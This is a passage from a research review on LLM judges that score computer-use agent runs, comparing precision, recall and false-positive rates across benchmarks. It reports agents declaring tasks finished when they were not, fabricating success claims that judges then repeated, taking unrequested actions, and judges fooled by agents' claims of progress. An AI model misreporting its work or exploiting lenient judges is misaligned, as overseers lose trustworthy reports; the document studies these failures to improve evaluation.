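One way to measure unnoticed failure is to count how often an agent declares a task finished when it is not. Yang and colleagues report that on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, their agent fell short of full marks on 79 tasks. On 76 of those, it called its "finish" command, claiming that the work was complete.

We can't tell from this count of wrong claims how many of the errors were invisible on the screen. Yang and colleagues examined the 79 tasks by hand and attributed 38 mainly to reasoning errors, such as a wrong value or a misread instruction. If an agent puts the wrong number in a visible cell and then declares success, its claim is false, but a judge could find the error in a screenshot. Many of the 79 runs also earned partial credit. The agent worked mostly through code, so much of what it did would not have appeared on a screen.

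ParaGUI, the system that Yu and colleagues tested on ParaGUIBench, completed 46.4% of the 233 tasks and failed about 125. In this system, a false claim can arise at two levels. Each worker agent sees only its own part of the task and returns a summary, and a planning agent combines the summaries and decides whether to stop. The combined result can fail the original instruction even if every worker did its own part correctly. Yu and colleagues therefore judge success by the state of the environment, not by the agents' reports. As with the figures from Yang and colleagues, counting the false claims among these failures would measure how reliable the agents' reports are, but the failures might still be visible on the screen.

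Shao and colleagues define a silent failure differently, as one in which the software behaves wrongly without crashing or stopping. This describes 119 of their 335 cases (36%). Screenshots may still show some of these errors, such as an agent clicking the wrong item and continuing, even though the software gave no warning.

Annotations by Suh and colleagues come closer to measuring what the screen leaves out. An annotator examined 19 runs that an inspecting judge had rejected and confirmed 16 of them as failures. For each of the 16, the annotator looked for the first step at which a person who saw only the screenshots could tell that something had gone wrong. Ten had such a step. In the other six, the failure happened inside a script and never appeared on the screen.

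The share of 6 in 16, or 38%, is a rough guide at best. Even a random sample of 16 runs would give a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 61%, and this sample was not random. It included only runs that a judge with access to the machine had rejected, and it left out failures caused by missing software libraries, which were the most common kind and also did not show on the screen. The runs came from programs that mixed clicks with scripts and shell commands, so the share could be quite different for an agent that only clicks and types.

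Larger collections also have selection problems. Shao and colleagues started with about 2,000 issue reports, narrowed them to 208 candidates and confirmed 99 defects. They then searched the other applications for the same mistakes and counted each one they could reproduce, which brought the total to 335. This total shows that the mistakes are widespread across applications, but not how likely a particular run is to fail. The method may also undercount silent failures, because people can report only the problems they notice.

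Case collections therefore can't establish how often screenshots fail to show whether an agent finished its task. A better estimate would need a random sample of failed runs from a defined set of tasks, with complete recordings and a reliable check of the final state. Annotators could then mark the first visible sign of failure in each run, as Suh and colleagues did, and count the runs with none.

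## How often judges disagree with human reviewers

Several research teams have had people label hundreds of runs and then counted how often a judge's verdict differed from theirs. These counts give error rates, which collections of cases can't provide. To interpret the rates, readers need to know what evidence the judge was given and whether the reviewers had access to more.

### Web runs with expert labels

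For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs from agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The tasks came from five web benchmarks, which cover self-hosted copies of shops and forums, live websites, and office work on the business platform ServiceNow. Six researchers who work on web agents reviewed the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning. When the screenshots were not enough, they could consult the accessibility trees and open the environment. They discussed ambiguous runs until they agreed on a label. A second reviewer relabelled all of one agent's runs on one benchmark and agreed with the first reviewer on 89.3% of them.

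The judges had less to go on. Nine of the twelve used a simple design in which a model reads the task, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the final page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree. These are their results on the 1,106 runs in the test set:

| Model | Precision, tree | Precision, screenshot | Recall, tree | Recall, screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 68.1% | 83.1% | 80.3% |
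| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 69.4% | 81.6% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 67.7% | – | 79.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 64.5% | 89.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 64.5% | 86.1% | 78.3% |

Two more judges followed the design of Pan and colleagues and had a precision of about 68%. The last judge, NNetNav, had a precision of 52.5%. It uses a model's summary of how the accessibility tree changed during the run.

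No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. The published rates imply that the test set contained 295 successes and 811 failures. They also imply that the best judge accepted 351 runs, of which 106 had failed. Those 106 were only about 13% of all failures (the false positive rate), because failures were almost three times as common as successes.

The two measures diverged widely on the ServiceNow tasks. On the basic tasks, called WorkArena, the agents succeeded in 37 of 64 runs, and the same judge had a precision of 94.6%. On the multi-step tasks, called WorkArena++, the agents succeeded in 52 of 348 runs, and the judge's precision fell to 63.0%, even though it accepted a slightly smaller share of the failed runs (about 6%, compared with 7% on the basic tasks).

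Many of the failures were probably easy to recognise. Rosset and colleagues later re-examined the collection and found that 663 of its 946 failed runs had exceeded their step limit. If the best judge rejected all of these, its 106 false positives would be roughly 44% of the failures in which the agent stopped by itself. That is an upper limit, but it suggests that the judge accepts failed runs with a normal ending more often than 13% of the time.

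### Believing the agent's account

Lù and colleagues tested four versions of the GPT-4o mini judge to see what the final page contributes. Given only the agent's actions and reasoning, the judge had a precision of 60.7% and a recall of 73.9%. Adding the final screenshot raised these to 64.5% and 78.3%. Adding the accessibility tree as well lowered precision to 62.1%, so the extra material seems to have distracted the judge. The small gain from the screenshot suggests that this judge relied mainly on what the agent wrote about its own work.

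The written error cases, which concern judges based on GPT-4o, fit that explanation. In one WorkArena++ run, the user wanted a search filter that included a particular ID. The agent tried and failed several times to apply the filter, then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. No filter was active, but the judge repeated the agent's claim in its own reasoning and marked the run as successful.

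In another run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the *first* row but stated in its reasoning that it was in the requested position. The judge accepted that too. Lù and colleagues link this type of error to judges that don't see the screenshots, which would have shown the layout. The final product page alone would not have helped much, because it doesn't show where the product was in the list.

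Judges also accepted runs where the agent reported its actions accurately but had not done everything the user asked. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart, reported that it had found the product, and stopped without buying it. The judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" it. In a fourth case, the user wanted to know the driving time between two places in Pittsburgh. The travel time was on the screen, but instead of answering, the agent used an action that declares a task impossible. A judge with access to the screenshot noted that the time was visible and accepted the run.

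None of these four errors involves a hidden file or database record. The evidence was in the trajectory, though in the second case the judge did not receive the part that contained it.

### The benchmarks' own checks

Lù and colleagues also compared the benchmarks' scripted checks with the expert labels. The checks had a precision of 83.8%, higher than any judge's, but a recall of only 55.9%. They accepted 32 of the 811 failed runs and rejected 130 of the 295 successful ones.

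Some rejections came from rigid matching. One WebArena task is to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, but the check failed the run because it accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park".

The GPT-4o judge overestimated the agents' success rates, while the checks underestimated them. The experts put the Claude agent's success rate at 33.0%, compared with 38.0% according to the judge and 20.4% according to the checks. For the Qwen agent, the figures were 22.3%, 31.7% and 19.5%. The judge overestimated the Qwen agent's rate by more than nine percentage points but the GPT-4o agent's by only four, so subtracting a constant would not correct its error.

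Some of the expert labels are also open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues drew 30 runs that the experts had labelled successful and in which the agent had stopped within its step limit. Their own reviewer considered 8 of them failures (27%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 44%). In one, the task was to open the item whose picture is a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. If that reviewer is right, the judges' precision was even lower than the table shows.

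### Newer models with the same design

The judge models in *AgentRewardBench* date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted the simple judge from *AgentRewardBench* for Android phones and ran it with five models, most of them newer. Precision was now between 80% and 91%.

At least part of this apparent improvement arises because 53% of the phone runs were successful, about twice the share in the web collection. The published rates imply false positive rates of 9% for GPT-5-mini, 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 23% for GLM-4.6V and 27% for Qwen2.5-VL. Gemini's 13% matches GPT-4o's rate on the web runs. If Gemini had judged a collection with 295 successes and 811 failures at these error rates, its precision would have been about 72%, not 88.6%.

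It did recognise more of the successes, 92% compared with 83%. But phone tasks and web tasks differ in difficulty, so the two sets of figures can't show how much the models have improved.

### Scoring each screenshot against each requirement

Rosset and colleagues designed their judge, the Universal Verifier, to avoid missing evidence in long recordings. Their example task is to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and then buy it on Amazon. A model first writes the criteria from the task alone. In earlier versions, a single model call wrote and scored the criteria, and it tended to choose criteria that matched what the agent had done.

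The verifier then scores each screenshot with one model call. In the face-wash run, a screenshot from the middle scores 10 for identifying the product and 0 for everything to do with Amazon. The last screenshot scores 0 for identifying the product, 6 for finding it on Amazon and 10 for progress towards the purchase. For each criterion, the verifier keeps only the few most relevant images and examines them more closely. When two images score the same, it chooses the later one, which is more likely to show the current state. In a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier examined ten images more closely and used 65 model calls in total.

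The verifier scores the criteria twice, once from the agent's actions and text and once with the screenshots added, and treats any difference between the two scores as a possible false claim. If the text contradicts a screenshot, the screenshot takes precedence. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. A judge that checks only the abstract's general topic would probably miss the error.

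A separate step looks for actions the user did not request. For example, an agent asked to compare delivery times for a car part also put the part in the shopping cart. Finally, the verifier decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

### How low the error rate is

Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with the WebVoyager judge of He and colleagues and with WebJudge, by Xue and colleagues. In-house reviewers labelled 140 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. The table combines this comparison with tests in which the verifier ran on other models:

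| Judge | Model | False positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.53 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 15% | 25% | 0.59 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

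The paper's summary contrasts false positive rates of at least 45% for WebVoyager and at least 22% for WebJudge with 1% to 8% for the Universal Verifier. The WebVoyager and WebJudge figures come from the older models. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier's advantage comes from its design and not from a stronger model. The kappa scores support this, since the verifier scores higher than a competitor whichever of the three models they share. But with GPT-4o the verifier accepted 36% of the failures, so its near-zero false positive rate also depends on the newer model.

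The 1% also needs some caution. The published rates imply that only about 59 of the 140 runs were failures, and even a judge that accepted none of 59 failed runs could have an underlying false positive rate of around 5%. The team also developed the verifier over 32 rounds of changes by measuring its agreement with the labels on these same runs, so it may do less well on others.

A second set of runs comes closer to an independent test. Reviewers working for the company Browserbase labelled 106 Fara-7B runs on live websites, with at least two people per run. WebVoyager's false positive rate was 60% with its original model and 28% with GPT-5.2. WebJudge's rates were 40% and 26%, and the Universal Verifier's was 8%.

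The Browserbase reviewers labelled each run twice. At first they saw the task, the verifier's list of criteria without scores, and the trajectory. Then they saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning, and could change their minds. The error rates above use the second set of labels:

| Reviewers' labels | Verifier's false positive rate | Verifier's false negative rate | Kappa, verifier and reviewers | Kappa, two reviewers |
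|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the verdict | 5% | 62% | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| After seeing the verdict | 4% | 35% | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Therefore, the paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other holds only after the reviewers have read its verdict. Before that, the kappa between the verifier and the reviewers was well below the kappa among the reviewers. The false positive rate is low in both rows.

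Although the verifier had a low false positive rate, the rates in this table imply that it accepted 15 of the 106 runs, and that the reviewers considered 4 of those 15 to be failures. Its precision was therefore 73%, close to that of the best judges in *AgentRewardBench*. Precision was this low because Fara-7B rarely succeeded on these tasks, so a few false positives made up a large share of the accepted runs.

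### Failures that people missed at first

After reading the verifier's reasoning, the Browserbase reviewers changed 34 of their verdicts, about one in six. They changed 31 of these from success to failure, agreeing with the verifier. The number of runs rated successful in their combined labels fell from 29 to 17.

An agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. One reviewer explained that they trusted the result because the agent had set the right filters and sorted the cars by price, but a cheaper car was visible in the filtered list. In another run, the agent found a set of neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn but never gave the user the list. In both cases, the reviewer overlooked evidence of failure in the record because the run looked competent.

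In a third case, an agent listed the services available at several UPS pick-up points, and they sounded like normal UPS services. The reviewer accepted the list at first, then checked the screenshots again and found that none showed those services. The list might still be correct, but nothing in the record supported it.

These changes do not prove that the verifier was right in all 31 cases, because people may defer to a detailed explanation from a system that seems careful. Showing some reviewers deliberately wrong verdicts would help distinguish persuasion from correction. In the Porsche and UPS cases, the reviewer named specific evidence, so correction is the more likely explanation.

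Rosset and colleagues switched the WebVoyager judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 without changing its instructions or screenshots. A model that was simply stricter would accept fewer failures but also fewer successes. GPT-5.2 did reject more successes, but balanced accuracy rose from about 66% to 73% on the in-house runs and from 64% to 77% on the Browserbase runs. Some of GPT-4o's errors must therefore have come from not using evidence it had received.

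The same change slightly lowered WebJudge's balanced accuracy on both sets, which means that GPT-5.2 mostly made it stricter. WebJudge doesn't receive the agent's final answer, so even with a stronger model, it can't check whether the agent reported the right thing when a task asks for information.

### Disagreement with the judges that benchmarks use

Labelling runs by hand is slow, so Rosset and colleagues also used their verifier as the reference on a larger scale. They applied it to nearly 3,000 runs by Fara-7B and GPT-5 that three benchmarks had already scored with their own judges:

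| Benchmark | Agent | Success rate, benchmark's judge | Success rate, Universal Verifier | Share of runs rejected by the verifier that the benchmark's judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% | 60% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% | 72% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% | 23% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% | 49% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% | 25% |
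| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% | 49% |

The last column would be the false positive rate if the verifier were always right, but it rejected about a third of the successful runs in the labelled sets. If it did the same with Fara-7B on WebVoyager, the agent's true success rate would be about 55%, halfway between the two estimates. The same correction gives GPT-5 a success rate above 100%, so the verifier must reject a smaller share of GPT-5's successful runs, and its error rates evidently vary too much between agents to be carried over from one to another.

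When the agent is GPT-5, the benchmarks' judges accept a larger share of the runs that the verifier rejected. This could be because a stronger agent's failures look more convincing, or because GPT-5 succeeds more often, so the verifier's rejections include more runs that really succeeded. The table can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Errors on phones and desktops

Wang and colleagues had nine graduate students label 931 phone-agent runs in 68 Android apps. Two to four students labelled each run independently, and pairs agreed 88.4% of the time. The researchers then tested six judge designs with five models each, and accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The published rates imply that the false positive rate ranged from 6%, for a judge that missed more than a third of the successes, to 40%, for one that missed almost none.

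The most accurate judge, also one of the simplest, read the actions along with up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. In a related test at roughly equal cost, GPT-5-mini was 91.2% accurate with 16 screenshots at a quarter of their original resolution and 86.6% accurate with 192 screenshots at one sixty-fourth, so the extra screenshots did not make up for the lost detail.

To find out why judges err, Wang and colleagues ran the five judge designs from earlier benchmarks with GPT-5-mini and with Qwen2.5-VL, then examined the runs that at least four of the five got wrong. With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such runs, 30 of them false negatives. In 12 runs, the judges relied too heavily on the final screenshot and missed that the task had been completed earlier. In 7, the agent had made a change that was not apparent in the screenshots.

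Qwen2.5-VL produced 78 cases, and 71 were false positives, in which the judges accepted failed work. In 27 of these, they overlooked a condition in the task, such as a request for the *nearest* car park. In another 27 they accepted partly finished work, and in 17 they accepted a screen that resembled success without checking the actual answer. The other model, given the same recordings, mainly erred by rejecting finished work. Only 22 runs appeared in both models' sets of cases.

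On desktops, Sumyk and Kosovan compared their five final-screenshot judges with the benchmarks' own success labels instead of human reviewers. GPT-4o matched the labels on 91% of macOS tasks, 77% of Linux tasks and 71% of Windows tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched them on 89%, 79% and 75%, respectively. The three smaller open models matched them on 82% to 87% of macOS tasks and 66% to 73% of Linux and Windows tasks. These figures are hard to compare with the others because a judge's accuracy depends on how many runs succeeded.

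### When the reviewer sees no more than the judge

Human labels are a good test of whether a judge reads the record correctly, but a weaker test of whether the agent finished its task, because a reviewer who sees the same screenshots as the judge is missing the same evidence.

In the earlier example, 100 of a benchmark's 400 runs leave identical records, although the agent saved the file in only 70 of them. If the other 300 runs are 100 obvious successes and 200 obvious failures, a reviewer and a judge who both read the records perfectly will accept the 100 obvious successes and, because saving was more likely than not, all 100 ambiguous runs. They agree on every run, so the judge has a false positive rate of 0%, a precision of 100% and a kappa of 1 when measured against the reviewer. When the judge is measured against whether the file was actually saved, its false positive rate is 13% (30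 of 230 failures), its precision is 85% and its kappa is 0.85.

Adding reviewers doesn't help if all of them see the same record, so what they could see matters more than how many there were:

| Study | Source of the labels | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | Six web-agent researchers | Trajectory, accessibility trees and, if needed, the environment |
| Rosset and colleagues, in-house runs | In-house experts | Trajectory |
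| Rosset and colleagues, Browserbase runs | At least two contracted reviewers per run | Trajectory and criteria, later also the verifier's verdict |
| Wang and colleagues | Two to four graduate students per run | Task, recording, actions and the agent's reasoning |
| Sumyk and Kosovan | The benchmarks' success checks | The evidence each check was written to read |

Only Lù and colleagues' reviewers could check the website itself as well as the recording. They could find hidden state there only if the site still held the result of the agent's run. A reviewer who opened a fresh copy of a shop's site could see how the checkout works, but not whether the agent's order went through. On live websites, the relevant page may also have changed before the review.

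In the phone study, when Qwen2.5-VL's judges accepted failed runs, the causes were overlooked conditions, unfinished work and superficial resemblance, all of which a careful viewer can notice in the recording. If a failure left no trace in the recording, the students would normally have labelled the run a "success" too, and a judge that accepted it would have counted as correct.

The Browserbase reviewers also saw the verifier's list of criteria, even in the first round. If the list left out a requirement, both the reviewers and the verifier could overlook it, which would raise their agreement without making either more accurate.

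How much the blind spot matters depends on the tasks. For one of their six sources, the AndroidWorld benchmark, Wang and colleagues could compare the students' labels with the results of a script that inspects the phone's state. The two matched on 94.6% of the 205 AndroidWorld runs, and either could have been wrong on the other 11. For these tasks, the recordings seem to have shown most of what the script could find on the device.

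Screenshots also show relatively well whether an agent finished the web tasks used to test the Universal Verifier. Many of these tasks ask for information that appears on a page, and if a task involves a purchase, an agent without explicit permission is supposed to stop before completing it. A reviewer can see a filled cart in a screenshot, but would have to trust the site's confirmation message if the agent had placed the order. A false positive rate of 1% to 8% on such tasks is therefore weak evidence of the rate on runs that end with a saved file or a changed setting.

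## Tests with failed runs that look competent

The failed runs in those comparisons were of mixed kinds, so we can learn little from the error rates about how judges handle a run that looks competent but gets one requirement wrong. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù and colleagues test this directly. They recorded people competently completing desktop tasks, then gave the judge each recording with a request slightly different from the one the person had completed.

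### Swapping the instructions

An annotator started with one task and derived a second that differed in a requirement affecting success. The tasks had to be similar enough that doing one by accident would be a recognisable way of failing the other. The annotator then recorded both tasks using the same programs and no AI assistance. The recording of the first task is a candidate for a valid run when paired with its own instruction, and for a failed run when paired with the second task's instruction.

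After removing pairs whose instructions meant the same thing, the team had 425 pairs and 850 recordings. Reviewers checked whether any recording also satisfied the other instruction in its pair, and kept all 850 swapped combinations as failures. They excluded 327 of the 850 candidates for valid runs because they could not resolve their doubts about them, which left 523. Most tasks involve exactly two applications. The annotation company reported about 6,080 hours of work, or more than seven hours per recording.

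Reviewers sorted all but six of the failures into three types:

- A *critical mistake* misses the main goal (273 runs).
- A *bad side effect* reaches the goal, but an action the user did not request creates a cost, a risk or something to clean up (232 runs).
- A *misunderstanding* is a coherent run that misreads a condition without causing outside harm, so a short correction would fix it (339 runs).

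Lù and colleagues set aside 162 items for developing their prompts and divided the rest by difficulty. Three open models (Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B, Inkling and Kimi K2.7 Code) each judged every item eight times. Items with at least 6 wrong verdicts out of 24 went into the hard subset, which has 227 valid and 301 failed runs. The easier subset has 234 valid and 449 failed runs. It contains 80% of the critical mistakes outside the development set but only about half of the side effects and misunderstandings, so runs that miss the main goal are apparently the easiest to catch.

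### Three runs from the benchmark

The logo with a pentagon, described earlier, is one of these swapped runs. The person in the recording included a pentagon because the partner task called for one, but the judge received the instruction specifying a triangle. To reject the run, the judge has to notice the word "triangle", find a frame that shows the shape and compare the two. The pentagon is on the canvas at step 38 and in the finished image at step 105, but most of the judge's input shows correct work.

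In one 195-step run, the recording shows someone publishing changelog content (a list of changes to a product) that the judge's instruction did not request. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run. A judge that checks the instruction item by item could find everything done and miss the extra action, because no item mentions it. The judge also has to search the recording for unrequested actions, which is why Rosset and colleagues gave their verifier a separate step for them.

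Claude Opus 4.7 also accepted a run in the planning tool Trello and the messaging program Slack, in which the agent posted the status update to an organisation-wide channel. That was the wrong channel under the instruction the judge had received. GPT-5.5 rejected the run.

### Lenient and strict judges

The table shows results on the hard subset, with balanced accuracy on the easier subset in the last column. Judges with tools choose which files to open, while direct judges receive the whole recording at once.

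| Model | How it reads the recording | Valid runs accepted | Failed runs rejected | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy, easier subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Direct | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 94.6% |
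| Qwen 3.6 27B | Tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Direct | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | Tools | 77.1% | 52.2% | 64.6% | 90.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | Direct | 95.2% | 43.9% | 69.5% | 92.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Tools | 61.7% | 31.9% | 46.8% | 87.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Direct | 63.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 86.6% |

Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, reading directly, accepted 169 of the 301 failed runs, a false positive rate of 56%, but rejected only 11 of the 227 valid ones. GPT-5.5 with tools accepted only 30 failed runs but rejected 64 valid ones. Claude Opus 4.7 made both kinds of error at similar rates, accepting 74 failed runs and rejecting 53 valid ones.

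Models with similar balanced accuracy can make different kinds of errors. With direct reading, Qwen 3.6 27B scores 77.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 77.4%, but Qwen accepted 116 failed runs and rejected 14 valid ones, while Gemini accepted 46 failed runs and rejected 68 valid ones. A developer who wants to avoid false positives would choose Gemini, and one who wants to keep as many successful runs as possible would choose Qwen.

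Strict judges sometimes reject a run over a detail that the reviewers did not consider a failure. In one task, the user wanted a copy of a code repository in a particular folder. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the run on the grounds that the copy was in GitHub Desktop's default folder. GPT-5.5 accepted it, matching the reference label.

The hard subset consists of runs that other models often misjudged, so its error rates are not estimates for ordinary work. The choice of those models had little effect on the judges' ranking. When Lù and colleagues built a separate hard subset from each model's errors, the rankings on the three subsets had correlations of at least 0.96. On the easier subset, Qwen 3.6 27B with direct reading had the highest balanced accuracy in the table (96.0%), well ahead of GPT-5.5 in the same role.

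Judges also had to name the type of failure. GPT-5.5 with tools both rejected the run and named the right type for 78% of critical mistakes and 73% of misunderstandings, but for only 24% of side effects. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 12% of side effects. Lù and colleagues suggest that a judge may see the requested output and overlook the action that makes the run unacceptable. But some of these low scores come from mislabelling. GPT-5.5 accepted only 30 failed runs in the hard subset, so it must have rejected at least 77 of the 107 side effects there. Across the whole benchmark, however, it named the type correctly in only about 56 of the 232 side-effect cases.

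How strictly a model judges a run can also depend on how the images are arranged. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges in a simple simulated world of rooms, doors and hazards. They took a successful run, changed one thing in the world and replayed the same actions, so that the run failed. A good judge should accept the original run and reject the failed one.

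GPT-5.4 accepted only 6% of the successful runs. Qwen3-32B accepted all of them when the frames were combined into a single storyboard, but it never rejected the failed run paired with one it had accepted. GPT-4o accepted 28% of the successful runs when shown storyboards and 78% of the same runs when shown separate images. These rates seem to come from only about 18 runs, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference for GPT-4o is large.

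### What tools change

Access to tools helped some judges in *AgentHorizon* and harmed others. GPT-5.5 became better at both accepting valid runs and rejecting failed ones. Qwen 3.6 27B's rejection rate for failed runs rose by about 4 percentage points, but its acceptance rate for valid runs fell by more than 18 points. Gemma 4 31B rejected far fewer failed runs with tools than without them.

The number of screenshots each judge opened may explain part of this. GPT-5.5 opened 12 per run on average, Claude Opus 4.7 about 8 and Qwen 3.6 27B about 6. Gemma 4 31B opened about one, the minimum the prompt required. Even 12 is only a tenth of a typical 121-step recording, so a judge with tools has to choose the right frames. If it relies on the action log to choose them, it can easily miss a problem that isn't in the log.

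The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing screenshots. Lù and colleagues shrank every screenshot to 512 × 332 pixels for direct judges, and for some models also merged four frames into one image. A judge with tools opened the image files itself, so GPT-5.5 may have done better with tools partly because the pictures were sharper.

The judge's accuracy also depends on the software that runs it. Qwen 3.6 27B had a balanced accuracy of 71.6% in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, 70.4% in the open-source tool OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands, another open-source tool. Missing and unreadable answers counted as errors, which can push a score below 50%.

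### Which errors the design isolates

A swapped run fails because the person did a different task, and the recording shows them doing it. Reviewers could tell from the same recording that the instruction was not satisfied, so invisible state is rarely the reason a judge accepts such a run. The judge has therefore missed the relevant frame, misread it, or seen the difference and decided that it didn't matter.

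This reasoning is weaker for direct judges, because shrinking or merging the screenshots may have removed the deciding detail. It is also weaker when a judge rejects a valid run, because one frame is enough to show that someone drew the wrong shape, but confirming that every requirement was met may depend on a file or folder that the recording never shows. The reviewers had unresolved doubts about 327 recordings and removed them, which suggests that this problem was common before the removal. Some cases may remain.

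Lù and colleagues also tested what happens when the judge receives less information. Without the instruction, but with every screenshot and action, Qwen 3.6 27B accepted 519 of 524 runs. Valid and swapped runs look equally complete to it until it knows what the user wanted. The results with the instruction restored but other evidence missing were:

| Evidence besides the instruction | Valid runs accepted | Failed runs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
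|---|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot only | 104 of 251 | 118 of 273 | 49.1% |
| Action log only | 205 of 251 | 181 of 273 | 57.7% |

The judge did no better than chance when given only the final screenshot. In many of these tasks, the deciding evidence must therefore appear earlier in the recording or be too hard to recognise from one image. Giving a judge only the last screenshot, as Pan and colleagues did in most of their experiments, would be a poor choice for such tasks.

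### Do agents fail in this way?

The failed runs in *AgentHorizon* are recordings of competent people, while judges normally evaluate agents. Agents also get stuck in loops, crash, stall or drift away from the task, and Lù and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out these failures. A judge can recognise many of them without comparing fine details, as with the step-limit failures in *AgentRewardBench*. A judge's false positive rate on swapped recordings could therefore be much higher than its rate on all of an agent's failures.

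The swapped runs in *AgentHorizon* more closely resemble real failures in which the agent stops by itself and reports success. Agents do open the wrong product, overlook a condition such as "nearest", or add an item to a shopping cart without being asked, and any of these mistakes could appear in a swapped run. The benchmark can't show how often agents make such mistakes, because the annotators chose which requirement to change.

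An agent's failed run may also be harder to judge than a person's, because the agent often explains what it is doing. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that judges mistake more failed runs for successes when the agent's written reasoning claims progress. The people in *AgentHorizon* left no such reasoning, so the benchmark does not include this source of error.

Using agents' own runs creates other problems. *OSReward* points out that recordings from existing benchmarks reflect the agent and step budget that produced them, may have unreliable labels, and sometimes have instructions too ambiguous for a definite verdict. Its test set therefore consists of new runs labelled by people.

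*SeekJudge* (2026) presents another benchmark, CUAStepBench, with human verdicts on whole runs and on each step for 278 tasks in 177 applications. Only about 500 of some 5,000 steps were wrong, which suggests that a failed run can contain a lot of correct work. The paper's judge, which combines DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, accepted 90.3% of the successful runs (recall), but only 64.0% of the runs it accepted had succeeded (precision). For a human expert, the figures were 84.1% and 80.3%. So judges can be too lenient even when the instructions haven't been swapped. The expert also disagreed with some of the labels. Lù and colleagues did not measure agreement between independent reviewers, so we don't know how close to 100% a careful person would come on *AgentHorizon*.

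A benchmark could include both natural and constructed failures. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) does this for agents that call software tools. It uses models' own mistakes, failures produced by rules (such as dropping a condition or substituting a name), and good runs with small edits to the agent's text. If computer-use judges ranked similarly on both kinds of failure, that would support using swapped recordings to compare judges. Lù and colleagues propose testing common agent failures alongside their pairs, but have not yet done so.

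### Reading the state of an interface

A model that overlooks a visible error may have misread the screen, or read it correctly and trusted another source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*. They tested models of the type used in agents, which often receive a text description of the page along with the screenshot. They altered one value in the text and left the screenshot unchanged. In one example, a button is labeled "Reservations" on the screen but "Budget Truck" in the text. The model had to choose which value the screen showed. It also answered the same question from the screenshot alone.

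The main measure, the perception-fusion gap, counts only the questions that a model answered correctly from the screenshot alone:

gap = questions where the model switches to the altered text / questions it answered correctly from the screenshot alone

When given only the screenshot, GPT-5.4 correctly answered about 112 of 120 questions about web pages. When it also received altered text containing a false value, it switched to that value on about 57 of those 112 questions (51%). Across seven models, accuracy from the screenshot alone ranged from 85% to 93%, and the share of correct answers that switched ranged from 30% to 75%. Two people who received both the screenshot and the altered text followed the false value 3% of the time.

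Most of these errors were therefore not failures of vision. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 that the screenshot was the authoritative source, its gap fell from 51% to 5%. When they blanked out the internal input for the false value in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model, 63% of the wrong answers changed to match the screen. Blanking out the same amount of unrelated text changed only 3%.

The same thing happens without any editing. Some websites update a clock, counter or price after the software captures the page's text but before it takes the screenshot. In 42 such cases, four open models reported the outdated text value between 38% and 88% of the time. The models relied more on the screenshot for icons and switches. On phone screens, five of the seven models followed the screenshot in at least 80% of such conflicts.

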